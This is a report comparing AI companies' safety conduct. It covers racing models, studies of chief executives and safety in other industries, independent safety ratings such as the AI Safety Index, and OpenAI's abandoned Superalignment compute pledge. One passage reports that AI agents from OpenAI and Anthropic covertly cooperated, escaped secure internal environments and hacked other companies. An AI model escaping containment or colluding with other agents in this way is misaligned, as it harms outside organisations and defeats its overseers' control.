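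Researchers dispute whether one company can start this process alone. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. Gan (2026) estimated the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule holding all three to their jointly optimal pace would reduce the risk to 6 percent. If only one laboratory kept to that pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 percent. The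 risk would then fall to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one from the common rule.

Each laboratory in this scenario bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and it can win customers from the others by arriving early. It will therefore delay another month only if doing so removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together), whereas the three acting together would delay a month for a reduction of 0.25 points.

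Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts, and the model can't confirm that competition makes real companies hurry. The jointly best pace is also close to a halt, with 0.06 percent of computing power going to capability research. Still, the gap between one company's restraint and a common rule is a problem for Amodei's "race to the top", because it is easier to persuade rivals to copy a safety technique than to give up speed.

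### What changes with the assumptions

The 2013 model has a single winner. If second place is worth something, the follower has less reason to undercut the leader on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model as a basis for agreements to share the prize, and Tan found that sharing could also remove the pressure to deploy a dangerous AI first. In Gan's scenario, halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the risk from 75 to 49 percent.

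Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dropped the single winner altogether. Their two firms earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, with the firms' top speed set at 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Pacing means developing no faster than safety research allows. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster in a race:

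- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from both firms racing outweighs the danger, and lasting joint pacing is impossible.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm prefers joint pacing, but neither wants to pace while the other races.
- Above (1 − g)α, the danger outweighs even what a firm gains by racing alone, so racing at all times is no longer stable.

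With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a front-runner that slowed down temporarily against a rival that never did would earn about 1.5 percent less than if it raced. When the danger is high enough, therefore, the conclusion that competitors must race fails, and so does Tan's conclusion that the size of the danger makes no difference. Between the two boundaries, two identical firms facing the same danger could behave in opposite ways because they expect different things of each other.

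Fudenberg and Koh also reached the opposite conclusion from the 2013 model about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how hard they must compete. Firms that keep watching each other can also use that information to punish cheating, and the threat of punishment helps keep both of them slow.

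Another assumption is that safety work only slows a team down. If some of it also improves the product, so that each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the front-runner can do twice as much safety work. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that means 0.6 instead of 0.3. If safety work doesn't reduce speed at all, the race to the bottom disappears. This probably applies to work that makes a model follow instructions reliably. It is less likely to apply to months of testing for a danger that may never appear, so a company could invest heavily in reliability and neglect such testing.

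The case against competition weakens further when customers pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled an AI developer selling access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally led these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of its safety work. The model left out catastrophic risks, which customers do less to prevent, partly because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the system, as Askell and colleagues point out. The 2013 model's pessimistic conclusion therefore fails for faults that customers notice and punish, but may hold for catastrophes.

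A regulator changes the calculation more directly. Suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.5. With a lead of 0.3 and a follower whose enmity is 1, the front-runner can choose 0.8 and still win, because the follower would have to go below 0.5 to beat it. The rule therefore raises the front-runner's safety from 0.3 to 0.8, which is more than the law requires. Askell and colleagues thought that regulation, liability and market forces were the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom in the same way. They also warned that regulators would struggle to measure AI risks and that companies could move abroad. A follower outside the regulator's reach can still win by choosing a lower safety level, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's condition that any slowdown must not exceed the US lead over China.

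This result also depends on safety and speed being a single choice, so that a rule about one limits the other. In Gan's model, laboratories choose their speed separately. When Gan required each of them to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk fell only from 75 to 54 percent, because they also raised their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan similarly concluded that the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 could reduce the danger through its safety audits but would not slow the race, because it set no limit on speed.

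## Studies of chief executives and safety in other industries

Researchers can't observe what OpenAI or Meta would have done over the last five years under a different leader. But thousands of firms in older industries have changed leaders, so researchers can compare what the same firm did under different people. Most of these studies are about profits. A smaller number look at social responsibility, workplace injuries and plane crashes, which are closer to how AI companies handle safety.

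### Separating the leader from the firm

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first large study of this kind in 1972. They followed 167 big American corporations in 13 industries for 20 years, using a method now known as variance partitioning. Researchers take the variation in firms' annual results and remove, in turn, the parts associated with the year (a recession, for instance), the industry and the company. They attribute any remaining differences between chief executives to the chief executives themselves. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) cites a typical American result, in which the year accounts for 4 percent of the variation in profits relative to assets, the industry for 12 percent, the company for 19 percent and the chief executive for 13 percent, leaving 52 percent unexplained.

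Scholars usually cited Lieberson and O'Connor's 1972 study as evidence that leaders matter little, but Thomas (1988) argued that it and later studies had consistently shown the opposite. Lieberson and O'Connor also found that leaders mattered more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, as the theory of managerial discretion would later predict.

The order in which factors enter the analysis makes a large difference. Most chief executives lead only one firm in the data, so any lasting feature of the firm can look like a feature of its leader. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) entered chief executives first instead of last, and the share of the variation attributed to chief executives rose from 18 to 53 percent.

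Researchers can get around this problem by studying managers who change firms, because a habit that a manager shows at both firms probably belongs to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked slightly over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more of about 600 large American firms. They first predicted each firm's policies from the year, the firm's usual behaviour and its finances, and then added who the managers were. This explained about four percentage points more of the variation on average. The gain was 11 points for the number of acquisitions, 5 for research spending and only 2 for debt. When a manager's first firm had carried one percentage point more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a point more than expected.

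Bertrand and Schoar also ran the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier. The link between the two firms' policies almost disappeared, which suggests that policies changed only after the managers arrived. But firms do not hire at random, and Bertrand and Schoar said they were not estimating a causal effect.

Later work has weakened their result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the study and mostly found smaller effects. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and these fake careers explained firms' policies about as well as the real ones. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from the statistical method.

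Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that firms' policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive left for unplanned reasons such as death or illness. Policies changed more than usual after other departures, especially when the board had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that boards pick leaders whose style suits a change they already want. An AI company's conduct might therefore shift under a new chief executive because the board, or the investors behind it, had already decided on the new direction.

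Leaders can still matter for how well a firm carries out its policies. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that many chief executives' deaths caused large rises or falls in their firms' share prices, and that these changes predicted the firms' later performance.

### How much of the effect is luck?

Quigley and Hambrick studied 1,015 American firms and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009, a much larger sample than Lieberson and O'Connor's. The share of variation in profit margins associated with the chief executive rose from 4 percent in 1950–69 to 16 percent in 1990–2009, while the share associated with the industry fell from 39 to 4 percent. They suggested that shareholders had begun to demand bolder strategies, that competition had become faster and harder to interpret, and that firms had more options. If they are right, fierce competition can make leaders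 matter more, which is a problem for the structural account.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that the method gives leaders credit for luck. Suppose a firm's profits depend on a coin toss, so that it earns 10 percent in a year with heads and nothing in a year with tails. One chief executive serves for three years and gets 10, 10 and 0. Her successor gets 0, 10 and 0. Her average is 6.7 percent and his is 3.3, and variance partitioning would credit the pair with 11 percent of the variation in profits, although neither of them did anything. Across many such firms, the average share is

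(number of chief executives − 1) / (number of years − 1),

which is 1/5, or 20 percent. If each of them served for ten years, it would be 1/19, or about 5 percent, because good and bad years would have more time to even out. Real tenures are short. Quigley and Hambrick observed each chief executive for between five and six years on average.

Fitza took a list of about 1,400 large American firms and their chief executives and replaced the firms' real profits with random numbers. Chief executives appeared to explain 13.3 percent of the variation in the random numbers, compared with 17.7 percent of the variation in the real profits. He concluded that only 4 to 5 percent of the variation in performance could clearly be attributed to leaders.

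Quigley and Graffin replied that adding thousands of variables to a model always makes it seem to explain more, even when the data are noise, and that a standard correction exists for this. With the correction, the chief executives' share was 13 percent for real profits and zero for random ones. Multilevel modelling, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within firms and firms within industries, gave 21.8 percent for real profits and 0.1 percent for random ones.

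That deals with the coin tosses, but a chief executive's luck can also last a whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin gave the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They expected such good and bad luck to cancel out over many chief executives. It would in the average, but variance partitioning measures how widely results are spread, and luck unrelated to ability adds to the spread. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leaders is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method is used.

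The reported rise since 1950 is open to a similar doubt. The unexplained part of the variation grew from 12 to 45 percent over that period, so there was more noise that could be mistaken for leaders' influence under the basic method. Multilevel modelling also showed a rise, from 9 to 26 percent, but it can't rule out luck that lasts a whole tenure.

### Leaders' values

Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, studied corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for its staff, customers, the environment and others beyond what the law requires. They chose it because setting up something like a safety programme is less likely to be accidental than having a bad year. They used outside ratings of American firms from the 1990s to 2015 to compare four methods of estimating CEOs' influence.

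| Method | Variation that goes with the chief executive |
|---|---|
| Compare leaders with their predecessor's record | 29.8% |
| Multilevel modelling | 22.3% |
| Remove year, industry and company effects first | 12.7% |
| Follow only leaders who ran two firms | 6.8% |

The highest figure comes from a sample of 1,199 chief executives, and the lowest from only 48 who moved between companies. Comparing leaders with their predecessors attributes to them nearly any lasting change during their tenure, while following those who moved measures only the habits they took with them. The true figure could be anywhere in this range, or outside it.

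Wernicke and colleagues still got 26.9 percent when they used the highest-scoring method on leaders who had taken over after a death, an illness or an ordinary retirement, so boards' plans for a new direction are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The figure was higher in industries where executives have more freedom (32.7 percent, against 27.0 where they have less). It was also higher, by a similar amount, in firms with more cash and other liquid assets. These gaps fit the mixed view, in which leaders' beliefs matter as far as competition allows, but they are small, and leaders still mattered a good deal where they had less freedom.

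When Wernicke and colleagues looked only at harmful conduct, the chief executive's share fell to 21.2 percent, and the industry's share rose to 13.5 percent from 4.1 percent for the overall rating. Avoiding harm is closer to AI safety than charitable giving is, so the lower figure for chief executives may be the better guide.

None of this shows which of a leader's qualities matter. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño tested values directly in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013). They classified 249 chief executives as more liberal or more conservative from their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Firms with liberal chief executives did more for social responsibility, particularly if the chief executive was powerful. Liberals kept this up when profits were poor, but conservatives cut back, and the researchers called the conservatives "fair weather supporters" (quoted in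 Social Science Space, *Left, Right and CSR*, 2013).

This is close to the question that matters for AI companies, which is whether a worried leader protects safety work when money is short. However, boards may choose chief executives who share the firm's politics, and some later studies found no link between a chief executive's ideology and social responsibility. The staff's politics may matter too. *Red, blue, and purple firms* found that political donations by employees of Fortune 500 companies also predicted social responsibility, with a stronger effect in firms that depend heavily on skilled people, as AI companies do.

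The values that researchers can measure also seem to have a modest effect. Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of the environmental and social values of chief executives at S&P 500 companies. Companies whose chief executives scored one standard deviation higher had social and environmental ratings about 2 percent higher. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a chief executive who scores higher than half of their peers and one who scores higher than five in six.

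### Financial pressure and safety

Investors can punish a company severely for missing analysts' profit forecasts. eBay's shares fell 22 percent after it missed one forecast by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used American workplace records to test whether managers let safety decline when they were trying to meet such forecasts. Their sample contained 868 firms and 35,350 annual records from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

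OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates at the firms that met or just beat forecasts were still 5 to 15 percent higher after Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences. At these firms, workloads had risen and managers had cut spending they could postpone.

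*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and near-accidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This may be because airlines short of money spend less on maintenance and training, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

Peter Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines found something different. He compared each airline's results with its own profit goal from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were far above or far below the goal, and their chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent of distance from it, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. This fits Caskey and Ozel's result better than Rose's. Managers who can still just reach a target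 have a reason to cut corners, while those who have clearly missed it gain little by doing so. Similarly, in the racing models in the previous section, a close rival is usually more dangerous than a distant one. An AI company a few weeks behind a competitor's launch might therefore take more risks than one a year behind.

Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms with more analyst coverage, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Outsiders who ask about injuries may therefore make workplaces safer, even though a profit target alone seems to make them more dangerous.

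These studies partly support the structural account. They found that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher on average at firms under pressure, but with an average difference of that size, one firm under pressure could still be much safer than another.

### Late adopters

Organizations under pressure to look responsible can adopt a safety practice without becoming much safer. In 1997 James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing the causes of errors and waste. Early adopters tailored it to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which won them approval from outsiders more than it improved their efficiency.

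A hospital could copy the standard version without being cynical, since it may have had fewer problems that the methods could solve, and approval is useful to an organisation that needs patients and funds. Still, the study gives some support to the idea of decoupling. If AI companies behave like these hospitals, the first safety frameworks should match their companies' actual testing more closely than later ones do, even if all the frameworks read much alike.

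### What carries over to AI companies

The findings on financial pressure probably apply best to AI companies, because they concern managers' incentives, which are similar in many industries. Meta and Google's parent company have for years faced pressure to meet analysts' forecasts, and Anthropic can expect the same now that its shares are publicly traded. Privately held developers have other targets, such as a launch date or the valuation they need for their next funding round.

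The findings on leaders apply less well to AI companies, mainly because there are few of these companies and founders still run several of them. Quigley and Graffin left out every firm that had only one chief executive during their study, because nobody can separate that person's effect from the firm's. The same rule would exclude Anthropic, which only Amodei has led, and Meta, which only Zuckerberg has led.

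Founders may also have more influence than the hired managers in these studies. A founder chooses the first staff and decides what the company is for, and those decisions can last for decades. Variance partitioning counts such lasting features as part of the company's effect, which is often larger than the chief executive's, so the studies could understate how much a founder's beliefs matter. Fee and colleagues' finding about boards is a poor guide to a company like Meta, whose founder has enough votes to choose its board.

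Catastrophic risk is even further from what these researchers measured. With one worker in 24 getting hurt each year, a large firm, its insurers and its regulator quickly learn when it has become more dangerous. If one AI company had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 2 percent chance, the first would have a 90 percent chance of causing none in ten years, and the second an 82 percent chance. Their records would most likely be identical, even though the second company was twice as dangerous. Researchers can't compare AI companies by counting catastrophes, so they have to compare what the companies do to prevent them.

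## Independent safety ratings of AI companies

The best-known comparison of what AI companies do to prevent harm is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes about every six months. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's fourth edition, from Summer 2026, covers nine companies, including Z.ai from China and Mistral from France.

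### How reviewers grade the companies

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they group into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and testing by outsiders before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the written policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks |
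| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | What the company discloses, what it has signed and how it treats regulation |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as research papers, news reports and the documents that companies publish with their models. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

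Seven experts in AI and its governance then grade the companies in the domains they know best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They judge companies against an absolute standard, so all nine could fail. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts within a domain, so one might base a risk-assessment grade mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities, and another mainly on whether outsiders did the testing. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

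### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
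| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and the three lowest-ranked companies failed.

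Anthropic has come first in every edition. In November 2024, when the index covered six companies, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) a D, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The leading companies' grades rose over the following year. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades and OpenAI slipped slightly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI and DeepSeek dropped from a D to an F. A lower grade does not always mean a company has become less careful, because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on serious incidents and military use.

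### Do other raters agree?

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, used a very different method, scoring only what companies had promised in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which were based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Companies scored lower if they wrote that they "may consider" doing something instead of committing to it.

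Anthropic came first with 34 percent. OpenAI got 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The five companies in both ratings rank in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute the swap to wording, since Meta committed more explicitly to working out how a disaster might happen, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. The gaps between companies are less consistent across the two ratings. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks to one point, and xAI is only four points behind Google DeepMind.

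G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 51 percent overall, so the leaders could improve a great deal just by copying their rivals.

A third rating, AI Lab Watch, shows how much the companies' order depends on what raters count. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 percent for planning for dangerous capabilities, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic and 0 for OpenAI. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35 percent and Google DeepMind 13. Anthropic's first place overall is fairly robust, but the raters disagree on who comes third.

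### Do worried leaders run safer companies?

At first sight, the index supports the view that leaders' beliefs explain how companies handle safety. The top three companies are the ones whose leaders, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Mistral came last, and reviewers thought it was the most dismissive of such risks.

Part of this match is built into the index, because one indicator gives a company credit when its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The effect is probably small. If all ten indicators in that domain counted equally, this one would add at most 4.3/60, or 0.07 points, to a company's overall score, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points.

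The grades for existential safety are a bigger problem for the belief account. Fear of extinction should make the most difference in this category, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and everyone else failed. The reviewers found that none of the top three had an explicit strategy, and placed them above the others because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The Independent reported that the winter 2025 grades were much the same, with no company above a D. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it.

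Supporters of the belief account could reply that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligent AI, so even the most frightened leader can't earn a good grade for controlling it. That would explain the low grades, but not why frightened leaders keep building AI. Explaining that requires a further belief, such as Amodei's view that a careful company makes the world safer by taking part.

xAI is the clearest counterexample. Elon Musk has warned about AI catastrophe for more than a decade. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Yet reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and one saw "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company had set thresholds for danger, but no procedure linked them to decisions about release. It failed on current harms partly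 because people had reportedly used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results. xAI also left the 2026 survey unanswered, which may have cost it some points, but silence can't account for all of this.

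The belief account can explain xAI in two ways. Musk's other beliefs may matter more than his fear of catastrophe. In Tan's model, for instance, a leader who trusts only himself to build safe AI has a strong reason to hurry. Alternatively, Musk's public warnings may be a poor guide to what he believes. In either case, outsiders can't predict a company's safety conduct from how strongly its leader warns about AI. The structural account's simpler explanation, that xAI started in 2023 and had to catch up, doesn't fully account for its grade either. Anthropic also started well behind OpenAI, in 2021, and reviewers now rate it the most careful company.

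### Other explanations for the order

The reviewers can mostly grade only what companies disclose, so they may mistake openness for safety. For example, the institute scored each whistleblowing policy out of ten and gave zero wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy, but it described one in the survey and got 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Z.ai skipped those questions and got 0, so its score doesn't show whether its staff are badly protected. Some ratings measure only disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, gives a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it, which is useful information but doesn't make a model less dangerous.

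Disclosure probably does not explain all of Anthropic's lead. Its letter grades in the five domains other than information sharing average 2.4, compared with 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The current harms domain depends least on what companies say about themselves, because outsiders can run the benchmarks. Anthropic came first there too, although Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both overtook Meta.

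The raters may also share Anthropic's outlook. The Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns, using the slogan "Fighting for a human future". David Krueger, one of its reviewers, initiated the extinction statement that Amodei signed, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that lobbies for AI regulation. People with these views will look for plans to prevent extinction, and a company whose leaders share them is more likely to have written such plans. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

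SaferAI is not a fully independent check either. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. Robert Trager, who joined the panel in 2026, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with several SaferAI researchers. Still, reviewers on the panel criticised Anthropic's military work, and one thought that the company's weaker promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If they simply favoured people who talk about extinction, they would also have been kinder to Musk's company.

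A company's age predicts its grade well. The three companies that failed all started in 2023, and the other six are older. Older companies have had more time to hire safety researchers, write policies and form relationships with outside testers. Wealth should help with all of this, but it isn't enough, since Meta and Alibaba are far richer than Anthropic and scored much lower.

Mistral and Alibaba Cloud both sell to businesses, and neither got a good safety rating, so having business customers is not enough to make a company handle safety well. Such customers could still help in combination with something else, since Anthropic's safety work also helps it sell to businesses.

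The companies also face different laws. All five that have published a safety framework are American-owned, and the other four are Chinese or French. California's 2025 law requires frameworks from the largest developers, while Chinese companies follow government rules and standards instead of publishing their own commitments. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law to make the comparison fairer. According to the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents set a higher minimum than in the West on some indicators. Reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly reflected these rules rather than the companies' own choices. Strict law does not guarantee a good grade, however, since Mistral is based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI, and came last.

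Finally, Anthropic's lead may come partly from the people who chose to work there. Published safety research and support for outside researchers both raise a company's grade, and staff do most of that work.

### Why nine companies are too few

Comparing average scores across three different ways of grouping the nine companies shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

| Companies divided by | Average if yes | Average if no | Difference | Difference without Anthropic |
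|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader had long warned of AI catastrophe | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| American-owned | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Started before 2023 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.99 |

The first group consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (which Hassabis still led when the institute collected its evidence) and xAI. A leader's warnings appear to add 1.13 points to a company's rating, but having an American owner or a few more years of experience appears to add about as much, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in the "yes" group in every comparison.

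Hardly any of the companies differ in only one respect, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of leaders' beliefs. Meta is the only American-owned company whose leader had not long warned of catastrophe, so the comparison among these companies depends on Meta. The others score 0.58 points higher than Meta on average, or 0.33 points higher if Anthropic is excluded. Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer match, since both are young American companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement, and their scores differ by 0.38 points. Amodei may be more worried than Altman, which could explain the difference, but Anthropic also sells more to businesses and has attracted a different staff.

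Statistical methods can't make this comparison reliable, because there are seven factors (a leader's beliefs and the six other explanations) and only nine companies. If a researcher used all seven factors to predict the companies' scores, the factors would appear to explain 7/8, or 88 percent, of the variation on average, even if the scores were random numbers. Fitza made a similar objection to studies of chief executives, though those studies had hundreds of firms.

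If Anthropic is left out, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the remaining companies, and companies with worried leaders still score higher on average. But the difference shrinks by almost a quarter, and it then depends on two companies that did fairly well and one that failed. The ratings' support for the belief account therefore relies heavily on Anthropic, which differs from the other companies in many ways besides its leader.

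### Measures that would do better

Better measures of safety conduct could at least keep disclosure from being counted as safety, though they would not increase the number of companies to compare. An outside auditor can read test results and internal messages that a company never publishes, but few companies have allowed anything like this. The Summer 2026 reviewers found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests, and some outside testers, including those used by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were paid by the companies they tested.

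This may soon change, because six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. But the agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could also choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. A bill in Congress would avoid that problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Two rival bills rely on independent organisations instead. For comparing companies, it matters most that the auditors apply the same standard to all of them and publish what they find.

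Outsiders can also test companies' models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that measures how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. The project found large differences between models, and the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These results don't depend on companies' survey answers. But the tests measure only how a finished model behaves, so they would miss great risks a company took in developing it.

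Incidents are another measure of what happens in practice. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments in summer 2026 and hacked into other companies. The index had rated these two companies highest, but its reviewers finished grading before the news came out. The incidents don't show that the two companies are the least safe, because both run a great many agents and may look harder for trouble.

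A fair comparison would need rates instead of totals. Suppose one company's agents work 10 million hours, and it checks all the records and finds four break-ins. Another company's agents work a million hours, but it checks only a fifth of the records and finds one break-in. The first company has four times as many known break-ins, but its rate is 0.4 per million hours, while the second's is probably about 5. Without common rules for checking and reporting, the more careful company would look worse.

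Researchers could also list each company's promises and check whether it kept them. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, for example, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. The White House deadlines will be easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. Researchers would have to keep the original wording of every promise, because a company could otherwise improve its record by promising less. The four highest-rated companies have all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

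## Safety spending and release timing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Few companies have made a promise about safety spending that is specific enough to check.

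### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with its work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research teams.

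The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team's share would have been 20,000. If the company had 500,000 chips three years later, those 20,000 would be only 4 percent of the total. The announcement did not make clear whether OpenAI also meant to spread the 20,000 evenly over the four years. If it did, the team would have 5,000 in any one year, or 1 percent of the later total.

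The broken promise fits the structural account, because ChatGPT had become hugely popular by then and serving its users took a great many chips. It also fits the belief account, because Sutskever had lost much of his influence after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so the leaders who cared most about the team could no longer protect it. But Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk only weeks before OpenAI made the promise, and he ran the company for almost all of the team's existence. A leader's public concern about extinction was evidently not enough to protect safety work when chips were scarce.

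### What companies disclose

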